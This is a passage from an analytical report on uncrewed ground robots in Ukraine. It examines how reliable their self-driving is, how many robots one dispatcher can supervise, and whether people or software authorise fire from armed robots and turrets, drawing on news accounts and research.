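Some news reports overstated the robot's autonomy. UNIAN, citing United24 Media, reported that it had travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* made much the same claim. Both contradict the regiment's figures, which include 1.4 kilometres of manual driving. The reporters may have meant only the other 18.6 kilometres, but readers would think they meant the whole mission.

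The operator also supervised the robot while it steered itself. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion and uses the call sign "Matematyk", said the operator monitors the robot's movement and intervenes only where necessary. Kopach expects such robots to depend less on a continuous link such as Starlink, but the regiment has not reported that its robot kept going after losing the link. If the link had failed on the 1.4 kilometres where the operator had to drive, the robot would probably have stopped there.

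### What does one successful run prove?

The regiment's first successful mission is very little evidence of reliability, because it would have had an even chance of going well even if such missions succeeded only half the time. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of missions succeed, the regiment would need 59 successes in a row. The regiment also chose which mission to announce, and units rarely publicise failures.

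The route was also unusually well prepared. A robot had just driven all of it, so it was passable at the time, which even a good aerial map cannot guarantee. But bombardment can quickly make a scan outdated. If a bomb craters the road after the scan, the robot's cameras have to detect a hole that the model shows as solid ground. The regiment has not published the age of the scan, the robot's speed, the weather or the light. The light matters because crews prefer to drive at night or at dawn, and Rana and colleagues found that their camera software was sensitive to lighting even by day.

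Scanning also takes work and exposes a second robot to attack. The regiment has not explained who steered the scanning robot. If a person did, people drove more on the first mission than they would have without the software: 20 kilometres for the scan and 1.4 for the delivery. The saving comes from using the scan again:

manual driving per mission = (20 km ÷ number of missions using the scan) + 1.4 km.

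This comes to 5.4 kilometres per mission over five missions and 3.4 over ten. But a scan that takes a lot of work gives a unit a reason to keep using the same road, which makes its robots easier to ambush.

### How often do self-driving vehicles need help elsewhere?

In research tests on rough ground, people have had to step in roughly every few hundred metres to every kilometre. Samineni and colleagues tested a small self-driving truck on a 563-metre route among hills, bushes and tall grass. Over three runs using only its onboard sensors, the truck needed ten manual interventions, about one every 170 metres, and did something risky three times.

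When the truck got stuck in the assisted runs, it requested an aerial map. It made eight requests, received six maps, and resumed driving after each one. The researchers do not report how many manual interventions these runs needed. The field tests covered about two kilometres in total, mostly in the three unassisted runs, so the assisted runs probably covered only a few hundred metres.

The simulations allow a better comparison, with 60 trials of each method on the same 563-metre route. The truck was placed exactly and the aerial maps were perfect, so the results are probably optimistic.

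| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Interventions per trial | Total time | Drone flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's own sensors | 48 of 60 | 5.3 | 782 s | None |
| Aerial maps on request | 60 of 60 | 2.9 | 633 s | 66 s |
| Continuous aerial mapping | 60 of 60 | 2.9 | 498 s | 498 s |
| Whole route mapped first | 60 of 60 | 2.9 | 745 s | 249 s |

Mapping the whole route beforehand is the method closest to the Lava regiment's. With it, every truck reached its goal but still got stuck almost three times per trip. On a 224-metre route with fewer difficulties, aerial maps did not reduce interventions. A map helps when the robot lacks information, but the robot can also get stuck on correctly mapped ground.

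Larger vehicles have done better. Triest and colleagues tested several versions of their software on an all-terrain vehicle around a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. The most cautious version averaged 16 km/h, needed one intervention and hit nothing. The version that did not estimate hidden ground needed four interventions.

| Test | Distance | Interventions | Average distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
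| Samineni and colleagues, truck's own sensors | about 1.7 km | 10 | 170 m |
| *Distilling Global Traversability Priors*, short-range planner only | about 1.5 km | 16 | 94 m |
| *Distilling Global Traversability Priors*, full system | about 1.5 km | 2 | 750 m |
| Triest and colleagues, no estimate of hidden ground | 1.4 km | 4 | 350 m |
| Triest and colleagues, most cautious version | 1.4 km | 1 | 1.4 km |

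The Lava run looks far better than any of these. The regiment described a single 1.4-kilometre stretch of manual driving, so there may have been only one intervention in 20 kilometres. But the regiment chose a road it wanted its robot to get through, while the researchers chose courses with traps. The researchers also counted interventions, whereas the regiment reported the distance a person drove. Its figure would be 93% whether an operator took over once for 1.4 kilometres or 140 times for ten metres each.

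The number of interventions matters most when nobody can intervene. If problems arise at random along the route,

chance of finishing unaided = e^(−route length ÷ average distance between interventions).

A robot that needs help every 1.4 kilometres on average has less than one chance in a million of completing 20 kilometres alone. One that needs help every 20 kilometres would succeed 37% of the time. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would have to average about 190 kilometres between interventions. Short gaps in the link are much easier to cross, and even the robot that needs help every 1.4 kilometres would cover 100 metres unaided about 93% of the time. This supports DevDroid's decision to limit self-driving to short stretches.

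Off-road computers also fail for reasons unrelated to driving. In hot weather, AlphaTruck's processor slowed so much that the truck could no longer navigate properly. On one outing, heat shut down its onboard router and cut its communication link. A hot day could therefore disable the self-driving software and the link to the person who would otherwise take over. Samineni and colleagues' radios overheated in direct sunlight, and they had to fit filters when grass and dust clogged their computer's cooling fans.

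AlphaTruck also cuts its own motor power when its radio link drops. Researchers built this in to stop a runaway truck, but stopping is what a Ukrainian crew would most like to avoid under jamming. The truck's successful runs therefore show only what the software can do with a working safety link.

### DARPA's claims

DARPA's off-road programme, RACER, began in 2021 and used much larger vehicles, but its public statements do not include a recent intervention rate. DARPA (2023) planned a second phase with longer courses and fewer interventions. In a later announcement (DARPA, 2024), Young described the goals as higher average speeds "at lower intervention rates", without giving a number.

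DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) claims that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests in autumn 2025, and that their software does not depend on GPS or previously mapped routes. In November 2025 soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise at the National Training Center in California. Young suggested that robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

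If the claims hold up, RACER is well ahead of the Lava regiment, because its vehicles did not need a scan. But DARPA does not state how many runs the vehicles made or how many failed. It also uses the announcement to invite private equity firms to invest in the technology, so it had reason to emphasize the best results. Young also says in the announcement that engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks, which may matter more in Ukraine. Even a day may sometimes be too long, though, because bombing can change a route overnight.

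### Can one person watch several robots?

The Khartiia Corps wants self-driving robots partly because driving by hand is exhausting. Its press service said that steering a ground robot takes hours of concentration and that a single mistake can end the mission. With self-driving robots, Kopach said, "the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". The final goal is for one dispatcher to supervise several robots at once, which appeals to an army short of soldiers.

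Software can also reduce an operator's workload without taking over the driving. Meng and colleagues had 15 operators steer a small robot over rough ground, with and without software suggestions for its route and speed. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 34.7 without the suggestions and 22.2 with them. The robot never exceeded 1.2 metres a second, slower than most Ukrainian robots, and it still needed an operator the whole time.

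Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, already assigns up to five large bomber drones to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press. The bombers fly more than 25 minutes each way by themselves, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. The pilot can schedule the strikes one after another, but a ground robot may need help at any moment.

The Lava figures give an upper limit for ground robots. If each robot needs a person for 1.4 of every 20 kilometres, and manual driving is as fast as self-driving, one person could at most serve

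20 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 14 robots.

With that many robots, the dispatcher would be driving almost without a break, and whenever two robots needed help at once, one would have to wait. This happens less often with fewer robots. If each of five robots needs help 7% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.93⁵, or about 70%. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 26%. Two or more need help at once the remaining 4% of the time.

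| Robots per dispatcher | Share of time spent driving by hand | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 1% |
| 5 | 35% | 4% |
| 10 | 70% | 15% |
| 14 | 98% | 26% |

Four per cent of a two-hour trip is about five minutes. That would be a small delay in a warehouse, but a robot waiting that long on an open road in the kill zone may not survive. The real figures would also be worse than those in the table, because a robot left waiting still needs help when the dispatcher turns to another robot.

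The estimate of 7% is probably also too low, because people tend to take over on the hardest ground, where they drive slowly. If the robot drove itself at 10 km/h and the operator managed 4 km/h, manual driving would take 21 minutes of a trip of about 133 minutes, or 16% of the time. The upper limit would then fall from 14 robots to six, and with five robots, two or more would need help at once about 18% of the time. The dispatcher also needs time to understand each situation before steering, particularly after watching a different robot.

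One person can supervise the driving of several robots more easily than watch for attacks on all of them. The UNIAN report suggests that self-driving frees operators to look out for mines and FPV drones, which is plausible with one robot. But a dispatcher who rotates between five robots' screens, spending ten seconds on each, leaves every robot unwatched for 40 seconds at a time, more than twice as long as an FPV drone needs to cover 500 metres. The dispatcher could still deal with a robot that had stopped at a fallen tree, but would often notice an attack only after it was over. In practice, nobody would be supervising the robots for attacks unless other people or automatic sensors kept watch.

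Robots wait for help less often if a unit pools its dispatchers. If two dispatchers each look after their own five robots, there is about an 8% chance at any moment that at least one robot is waiting. If they share all ten, a robot waits only when three or more need help at once, which happens about 3% of the time. Some operators already work 40 kilometres or more from their robots, so they could share robots without sitting in the same room.

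These calculations assume the robots need help independently. If five robots each need help 7% of the time, all five would then need it together about once in 600,000 moments. But suppose a jammer disrupts the whole area 2% of the time, and every robot there loses its position and needs a person. All five would then need help together at least 2% of the time, more than 10,000 times as often. Extra dispatchers would help little, because the same jamming could block their commands. Each robot would stop or drive on according to the settings its crew chose before it left.

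## Who decides when an armed ground robot fires?

In nearly every documented case, a person decides when an armed ground robot in Ukraine fires. Software on some robots can already pick out a target and aim the gun, and a few anti-drone turrets may open fire by themselves. Human control matters more for firing than for driving, because an operator can correct a wrong turn but cannot take back a shot. The Droid TW, a tracked machine-gun robot made by Ukraine's DevDroid, has a top speed of 7 km/h, according to *Droid TW-12.7*, a product page from the state arms exporter SpetsTechnoExport. At that speed, the robot takes more than eight minutes to drive a kilometre, while its bullets travel that distance in less than two seconds.

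Armed robots are a minority of the fleet. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, the director of the robot maker Tencore expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, at least 10 to 15% of them armed. That would be 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, though this is a seller's forecast. Ground robots also carry out only "a very small portion" of successful assault missions, while aerial drones carry out more than 70%, according to a representative of the Ukrainian armed forces quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukrainian commander says C-UAS UGV a possible ‘game changer’*.

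### From detecting a target to firing

An attack takes five steps: detecting a possible target, identifying it, aiming, authorising the shot and firing. Software can do the first three while a person still authorises the shot. Scharre would call a weapon that works this way semi-autonomous.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* describes a robot with AI that recognises enemy personnel, a computer that corrects the aim for distance, and a gun with a range of up to a kilometre. An operator controls the robot with a tablet or gamepad. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025) calls the software that detects, recognises and tracks targets by itself "additional equipment", so some Droids may not have it. SpetsTechnoExport offers a choice of manual or "AI-assisted automatic targeting", but does not claim that the robot fires without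 a command.

In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*, DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, describes the software as an aid to the operator. He says one mode alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves, and another looks specifically for people. The day camera can pick out a person at up to 1,000 metres, and the thermal camera at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather. So at night the gun can shoot further than the software can reliably find a person.

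| Step | What the Droid TW's software can do | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Raise an alert when something moves or a person appears | Watches the camera feeds |
| Identify | Pick out people or military vehicles | Decides whether they are enemies |
| Aim | Track the target and correct for distance | Aims by hand or lets the software do it |
| Authorise | Nothing reported | Decides whether to shoot |
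| Fire | Carry out the command | Gives the command |

By 2023, DevDroid had automated most of these steps in a turret for trenches. According to Army Recognition, the turret detected movement and people, raised its weapon above the trench, alerted the operator and aimed, and the operator only had to confirm. EurAsian Times quotes Poritskyi as saying DevDroid's mission is to "teach turrets to kill Russian soldiers on Ukrainian soil without human involvement". He told the BBC that he eventually wants robots that travel to a place by themselves, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them if necessary and return.

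News reports can make robots sound more independent than they are. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) says the Buria, a turret with an automatic grenade launcher, is mounted on robots that people can drive "autonomously" towards Russian positions. In the same article, an executive at Frontline Robotics, which makes the turret, says two operators drive the robot from 20 to 50 kilometres away. The Buria can also work "autonomously" for 48 hours, which probably means it can run that long without attention. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests one reason for the confusion. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed.

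Ukrainian soldiers consistently say that a person approves the shot. The deputy commander of the 33rd Mechanised Brigade's tank battalion, call sign "Afghan", told the BBC that robots can move and detect the enemy by themselves, but that the operator decides to open fire because a robot might pick the wrong person or attack a civilian. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the assault robot unit NC13, told CNN that "the final decision must always be made by a human" (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*). Both men have reason to reassure the public, but journalists have seen people at the controls. Reuters watched NC13's operators in a command centre use handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees.

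That scene also shows that a person can authorise fire without identifying anyone. The operators used a black-and-white video feed to shoot at an area where they believed Russian soldiers were hiding. Infantry also fire at suspected positions, but they can listen, shout or move to get a better view.

It is less clear how much discretion an operator has. In a night attack that the 5th Assault Brigade filmed, operators spotted an armoured carrier on a thermal camera and hit it with armour-piercing rounds from a Droid, according to razomua.media's *Droid Platform, Browning Machine Gun and Logistics NRK-Kamikaze*. The account does not mention whether they asked a commander first. Operators who can fire on their own judgement can act sooner, but one fewer person has a chance to notice a mistake.

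### The attack near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Khartiia, then a brigade of the National Guard, announced its first operation with robots in place of infantry. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* lists ground robots that laid or cleared mines, exploded or carried turrets, as well as bomber, FPV and surveillance drones. CSIS places the attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, and reports that no infantry took part. The robots that survived drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

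The attack was "fully robotic" in that only robots were on the battlefield. CSIS notes that people operated them manually from a distance, so people still made the decisions. The brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiariov, said that dispersed crews worked from a second line and had to plan their radio frequencies carefully. The attack may have needed at least as many people as an infantry assault, but they were in less danger.

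Its results are hard to judge. Dehtiariov said Khartiia had put 140 to 150 Russian soldiers, including the wounded, out of action since early December, but that figure covers all the brigade's fighting in that period. One purpose was to see how the Russians would respond, and he said they took it for a full-scale offensive.

In *Russian men v Ukrainian robots*, the British journalist Tucker (2025) gives a more detailed account of a Khartiia assault of this kind, in which more than five robots advanced on a trench across frozen, rutted ground and took turns to fire. Operators a few kilometres back steered them with joysticks while a commander watched through a drone overhead. The commander could see what an operator's camera missed, which provides useful slack as long as the commander and operator can speak before anyone fires.

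The assault still needed infantry. Soldiers followed the robots into the trench and suffered casualties on the way, and others had to retrieve two robots by hand, one stuck in a rut and one out of power. Khartiia claimed about 30 Russians killed, but Tucker could not establish how many the robots had killed. One officer told him that the machines fired "really precisely with AI". The operators used joysticks, so the officer probably meant that AI helped them aim.

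### A machine gun that held a position for 45 days

In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, attributes the claim to army officials and adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The corps is the only known source for the story.

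The robot was a Droid TW with a 12.7 mm gun. According to the Small Wars Journal, a drone above it detected enemy movement, and the remote operator received the targeting data in real time. Detection, identification and firing therefore involved at least two machines and probably several people.

The servicing schedule suggests that such a mission proceeds slowly. The ministry gives a load of 480 to 1,000 rounds, depending on the gun. If the robot carried 480 and its gun fired about 500 a minute, it could fire for just under a minute between visits. For the rest of the two days, its operators could only watch. Software that raises an alert is useful here, since people watching an empty screen for hours tend to miss things. But the operators would normally have time to look again before shooting.

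Mechanics also had to work on the robot about 22 times. If it drove the four kilometres back to its operators and returned at 7 km/h, the round trip took about 70 minutes, not counting the work. Over 45 days, the position would have been empty for at least 25 hours, unless another robot or a drone covered it. If the mechanics went to the robot instead, the mission still put soldiers at risk. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told CNN that robots would probably struggle to hold ground, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

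### Surrendering to a robot

According to The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026), two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region held a cardboard sign above their trench in the summer of 2025 to signal that they wanted to surrender, then walked to Ukrainian lines. This was probably the operation Zinkevych described to CNN, in which two Russians surrendered to NC13's ground robots and drones. He called it the first time robots had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová and colleagues consider the claim hard to corroborate.

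There is video of a second case, in which three Russian soldiers surrendered to a single ground robot in January 2026. The Lowy Institute places it near Lyman, while RTÉ places it in the Zaporizhzhia region, more than 150 kilometres away. The Lowy Institute also says it was probably the first surrender to a ground robot, which conflicts with NC13's claim about the previous summer.

Surrender is one of the hardest tests for automatic fire. The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who is surrendering, but software that looks for people or movement detects a man climbing out of a trench with his hands up just as it detects anyone else. An operator could see the gesture, read any written sign and hold fire. An automatic gun would have to recognise both in poor light and at a distance, and no maker has published evidence that its gun can.

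The safety of surrendering soldiers also depends on the link. If the picture freezes as they leave the trench, the operator may not know what they are doing. A robot that stops and holds its fire when this happens is safe for them, at least until the operator sees them again.

### Did 28 robots attack near Lyman?

The largest reported robot assault of the war is known only from Russian accounts. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to a pro-Russian blogger, Yuri Podolyaka, who circulated footage on 1 November 2026, and to a Telegram channel that published it four days later with a description of the weapons. A Ukrainian site that relied on Russian material dated the fight to 28 October. According to the channel, the Ukrainian Third Army Corps sent 28 robots, of which 18 carried two disposable AT4 anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers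 and eight carried explosive charges. Russian drones supposedly stopped the attack.

Ukrainian commanders had not confirmed it by 6 November. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war from open sources, linked the footage to the Lyman area only because the Russian account named a division that fights there. The channel also had a strong motive to report that its own side had destroyed all the attackers.

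Some Ukrainian media made the story sound more certain than it was. 24 Kanal presented it as a historic first and named a different Russian division from the one in Podolyaka's account. Ukraine's Focus reported it as a Russian claim and noted that it was unconfirmed.

Parts of the claim are plausible. In September the corps described how NC13 had used robots carrying pairs of Bullspike grenade launchers during an offensive called Vivaldi. The operators fired at Russian positions and then blew up the robots inside the fortifications. But Vivaldi had officially ended two weeks before the reported attack. NC13's deputy commander, call sign "Bar", also told Reuters in September that Ukraine did not make enough ground robots to send them in swarms.

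Even if the account is accurate, it gives little evidence of who authorised the fire. Controlling 28 robots remotely at once would take 28 drivers, plus up to 20 gunners if each gun or launcher had its own. 24 Kanal says remote control kept Ukrainian soldiers out of danger, which suggests that people were steering the robots. The 18 launcher robots would have had 36 shots between them, far fewer than a single machine gun, so a false alarm by one of them could have caused only limited harm.

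### Explosive robots and laid mines

Crews often turn a supply robot into a weapon by loading it with explosives. The 5th Assault Brigade used a logistics robot this way, and the Lowy Institute describes footage of another that carried 12 TM-62 anti-tank mines into a building where Russian soldiers were sheltering. Each mine contains about 7 kilograms of explosive, for a total of more than 80 kilograms. 24 Kanal reports that in May 2026 the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another delivered a 300-kilogram charge to their shelter.

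In the cases reported in enough detail to tell, a person steers the explosive robot to the target and decides when to detonate it. The approach may take half an hour, so the operator has many chances to wait or turn back, but cannot correct anything after the explosion. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who leads the robot unit of the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, told Delo.ua in 2025 that explosive robots were among the most successful his unit had used. In February 2026 he called their share of all attacks "insignificant", according to Rozouvan. Such missions may work well but remain rare.

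A person may steer a minelaying robot and choose exactly where it drops each mine, but nobody authorises the explosion that follows. An ordinary anti-tank mine explodes under whichever vehicle drives over it, perhaps weeks later. Under the definitions used for driving, the robot is teleoperated, but the mine operates unsupervised once it is laid.

Mines can also serve as simple explosive charges. In the assault that Tucker described, a Khartiia robot dropped two anti-tank mines into the Russian trench and withdrew before they exploded. They went off soon after the drop, at a place the crew had just seen, so the decision and its effect were closely linked.

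### How much harm could each weapon do before somebody stopped it?

Scharre's idea of damage potential gives a way to compare a remote-controlled gun, the same gun firing automatically, and a minelaying robot. Suppose the gun carries 480 rounds, has a range of one kilometre and fires 500 rounds a minute, or about eight a second.

For the remote gun, assume the same 1.5-second delay as in the driving example. If the operator realises while shooting that the target is a Ukrainian soldier, then

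rounds fired before the gun stops = 8.3 × 1.5 s ≈ 12.

Those 12 rounds could easily kill him, and perhaps others near him. The gun then stops if it fires only while it keeps receiving the command. If it kept following the last command after the link failed, it would use up its ammunition in 58 seconds. A timer that stopped it after half a second without a signal would limit the firing after the failure to about four rounds.

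Now suppose the gun picks its own targets and fires a five-round burst every five seconds. It could fire 96 bursts in eight minutes. An operator who is watching closely and takes ten seconds to recognise and stop a mistake would be too late to prevent the first two or three bursts. That is about as many rounds as in the first case, but they could be fired at two or three different people. If the operator is busy with another robot for five minutes, the gun could fire 60 bursts. If the link has failed and nobody can stop it, it could fire all 96. These are upper limits, since the gun can hit only people within its view.

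Suppose the minelayer drops 12 anti-tank mines ten metres apart, one every ten seconds, and finishes in two minutes. If the mines stay live for 30 days, the unsupervised period is more than 20,000 times as long as the supervised one. People have plenty of time to realise they mined the wrong road. But simple mines can't receive radio commands, so somebody has to warn every driver or send sappers or a robot to remove the mines.

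| | Remote gun | Same gun firing automatically | Minelaying robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | 480 rounds | 480 rounds, or 96 bursts | 12 mines |
| Reach | Up to 1 km in any direction, about 3 km² | The same | About 110 m of road |
| Time before a person can stop it | 1.5 seconds | 10 seconds if somebody is watching | Days, and only by going there |
| Harm before correction | About 12 rounds at one target | Two or three bursts if watched, up to 96 if not | Up to 12 vehicles |

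Each weapon needs a different safeguard. The remote gun's operator needs time to look before the first shot. The automatic gun needs a limit on the number of bursts and a working link. The mines need an accurate record of their locations, which jamming of satellite navigation can make wrong. If the robot's estimate of its position is 50 metres out, the map may show a mined stretch of road as safe.

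Human approval reduces errors mainly when the operator has information the software lacks. Suppose a robot guards a position for 45 days and its software flags ten people a day as enemies. If 1% of those flags are wrong, the software would make four or five mistakes. An operator who caught nine in ten would reduce the expected number of mistakes to below one. But if the operator sees only the blurred thermal picture that the software uses, both may make the same mistake, as happened when a soldier approved the Patriot launch against a British aircraft in 2003. Giving the operator a drone's view as well would help more than having them check the same picture again.

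### Can a person approve each shot at a drone?

An FPV drone can cover its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a robot defending itself against one must fire quickly. Yabchanka told Rozouvan that he wanted a defence against these drones "which is moving and has autonomy". He did not say whether it should fire without approval.

In Ukraine's best-known system, a turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and an operator then presses a button to confirm the shot. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the turret on 9 May 2026. More than ten units had it by then, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026) reports that the K-2 Brigade was the first to use it in combat. The turret can stop drones controlled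 through fibre-optic cables, which are immune to jamming.

Unmanned Airspace names the maker as UFORCE and describes a 7.62 mm machine gun with a range of 800 metres. These details match an earlier turret called Predator, so the two are probably the same. In August 2025, Fedorov wrote that Predator, mounted on Termit robots, could "automatically detect and destroy" drones, according to UNN's *Ukraine created a robot with an AI-turret that shoots down Russian drones*. That sounds like firing without approval, but his later and more detailed statement includes the button.

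Some other turrets may not need approval for each shot. In *Russian military upgrade Kuryer robotic system for automatic firing at enemy drones*, the Russian state news agency TASS interviews a crew commander whose regiment had fitted a faster automatic turret to a Kurier robot. He says the operator sets the direction, and the turret then follows drones and fires by itself. If accurate, this is the clearest report of a ground robot that chooses when to shoot. However, it is one soldier's account, published by a state agency, and his targets were mainly heavy bomber drones, which are larger and slower than FPV drones.

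In Ukraine, the strongest claims of autonomous firing concern fixed turrets that protect cities. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils AI-powered air defense turret, already shoots down Shahed UAVs* (2025) quotes the developers of one turret, Sky Sentinel, as saying that it does everything itself once it has radar data, including opening fire. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* reports an air force spokesman as saying that other turrets open fire "without direct operator intervention". But Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine shoots down Russian jet drones with robotic turrets for first time* quotes him as saying only that AI has removed human error. Babel may have paraphrased him too freely.

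| Weapon | Where it is | What has happened so far | Who gives the word to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator or similar AI turret | Ground robots, vehicles and boats | More than ten units had an AI turret in May 2026 | An operator presses a button |
| Modified Kurier | Russian ground robot | One crew claims success | The operator sets a direction, then the turret fires |
| Sky Sentinel | Fixed, near cities | The developers claim its first drones | Nobody, according to the developers |
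| Air force turrets | Fixed, some on bridges | The air force claims jet-powered drones | Accounts differ |

Anti-drone weapons on ground robots are still new. According to Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Robots Are Already Taking Down Russian FPV Drones*, most are in tests or limited use and mainly protect the robot that carries them. The 42nd Mechanised Brigade says one of its Liut robots shot down a drone with its machine gun. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* describes a video in which a Droid TW does the same using automatic tracking, but the article does not explain who fired. Yabchanka warned against promising that such robots would transform the kill zone within a year.

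Approval takes up little of the available time if the software detects a drone early. Suppose the software finds an FPV drone 500 metres away, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds, including the link delay, to see the alert and press the button. The drone flies about 42 metres in that time and is still more than 450 metres away. If the software finds it only at 100 metres, approval takes over 40% of the 3.6 seconds left. An operator who is looking at something else when the alert comes may not respond before the drone hits.

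The turret itself can be slower than the operator. UNITED24 Media's *This Ukrainian AI Weapon Can Shoot Down Over 100 Drones* (2025) gives an estimate of about 10 degrees a second for Predator's turning speed, and a 48-degree field of view for its wide camera. Turning through a right angle takes nine seconds, six times as long as pressing the button. If the turret keeps rotating to search all round, each direction is out of view for

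(360° − 48°) ÷ 10° per second ≈ 31 seconds.

An FPV drone at 100 km/h flies about 870 metres in that time, so it could cross the gun's whole 800-metre range and hit the robot without appearing on camera. Removing the operator would not help. A faster turret, or a separate sensor to direct it towards the drone, would gain much more time. The Russian crew commander claims that his turret turns ten times faster than the factory version.

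Human approval becomes a more serious bottleneck when many drones attack together. If 15 approached at once from 500 metres, an operator who needed 1.5 seconds for each could approve about 12 before they arrived. A gun that also had to turn and fire between approvals would engage far fewer. UNITED24 Media reports the developer's claim that 700 rounds are enough for more than 100 drones, but this allows only seven rounds, or about two bursts, for each. The article says real combat will probably take more rounds per drone.

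As a compromise, the operator can approve a period and a sector instead of each shot, for example firing at any drone that comes from the east in the next ten minutes. The Kurier's crew seems to do something like this when it sets the turret's direction. Approving fire this way resembles choosing where to lay a mine, although an operator with a working link can still switch the turret off.

Less dangerous weapons could also make automatic fire easier to accept. The 100th Mechanised Brigade has shown a robot that fires a net at an approaching drone, and Ratel Robotics has started mass production of net launchers. A net fired by mistake might bring down a friendly drone but would be unlikely to kill a soldier a few hundred metres away, as a stray machine-gun bullet could. A launcher also holds few nets, which further limits the damage it could do. But a net has a much shorter range than a gun,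 so the robot gets only one chance to stop the drone, when it is already close.

### How can a robot tell friend from enemy?

Makers and officials say much more about how their software finds targets than about how it recognises friendly forces. Fedorov's description of the AI turret covers detection, tracking and the button, but not how the turret identifies Ukrainian drones. Without a way to recognise them, an automatic turret could shoot down the drone whose video the robot's driver uses to steer.

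For now, the operator is the main safeguard. If they have time, operators can ask the drone's pilot or check where their own side is flying. Crews could also block the turret from firing in certain directions or at certain heights. This would protect a drone that hovers in a known place, but not one returning along an unplanned route.

Recognising soldiers is harder still. DevDroid trained its software on combat footage that included enemy soldiers, and the defence ministry writes of "enemy personnel recognition", but neither has published how often the software mistakes a Ukrainian for a Russian. Soldiers on both sides wear camouflage and body armour, and a thermal camera shows little of a uniform's colour. Vehicles are not much easier. Both armies use the Soviet-designed MT-LB, the type of carrier that the 5th Assault Brigade's Droid attacked, so software may identify the model correctly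 but not the side it belongs to.

CSIS reports that target recognition systems used in Ukraine have an average range of about one kilometre in combat and constantly need new data as the enemy changes its camouflage. Zinkevych asked CNN how anyone could be sure that AI would distinguish friend from foe, or that nothing would malfunction.

A robot or its operator can sometimes identify a target by its position instead of its appearance. If only a robot holds a position and no Ukrainian soldiers are ahead of it, anyone who approaches from the front is probably Russian. This may have made the 45-day mission simpler. But a wounded Ukrainian crawling back, a civilian or a surrendering Russian could also approach from the front, and position alone would not distinguish them from an attacker.

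Robots that hunt infiltrators, by contrast, may have both Ukrainian and Russian soldiers nearby, and neither a person's position nor their direction of travel shows which side they are on. Frontline Robotics' executive says that robots with the new Buria turret drive along tree lines to stop small Russian groups that have slipped through the Ukrainian defences. This is where automatic fire would be most dangerous. The turret fires grenades, so a wrong shot could also harm people near the target.

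According to CSIS, Ukraine's longer-term aim is to give every autonomous system access to a live map of friendly and enemy movements. The map could then keep a robot from firing near a marked Ukrainian unit. But the robot needs a data link and accurate positions to use the map, and jamming can remove both. Without them, the robot would have to rely on its cameras when its operator could no longer check the target.

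### Do opposing robots react to each other?

Accounts differ on whether ground robots have already fought each other. In the BBC report, Major Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands the K-2 Brigade's ground-robot battalion, says "robot wars are already happening". Poritskyi, whose company has made hundreds of armed robots, says in the same report that Ukrainian and Russian armed robots will meet "sooner or later". The Small Wars Journal also describes the first direct fight as still to come. Afanasiev may have meant any fighting in which robots replace people, or a clash that the others did not count.

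Russia has armed ground robots. Focus reports that Russian soldiers used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers to support assaults near Avdiivka in March 2024. Russian media say that the Kurier robot can carry a flame-thrower or a heavy machine gun. Armed robots from the two sides could therefore well meet in combat, but as long as both sides use operators, people would still direct the fight remotely.

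Automatic turrets come closest to machines reacting to each other. When the Kurier's turret follows a Ukrainian bomber and shoots, nobody has approved that shot. But the bomber usually has a pilot, who can turn away, call for help or end the attack. A dangerous spiral would need automatic responses on both sides, so that one robot's fire triggered the other's before anyone could intervene.

Such a spiral could begin with a false alarm. If a Ukrainian and a Russian robot each fired automatically at any source of gunfire within 800 metres, one mistaken burst could start an exchange that emptied both guns within minutes, and soldiers nearby might take it for an attack. If human operators approved each shot, one could still fire by mistake and the other would still detect gunfire, but the second operator could wait, look at the drone's picture and decide not to fire back.

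## Can one failure disable many ground robots at once?

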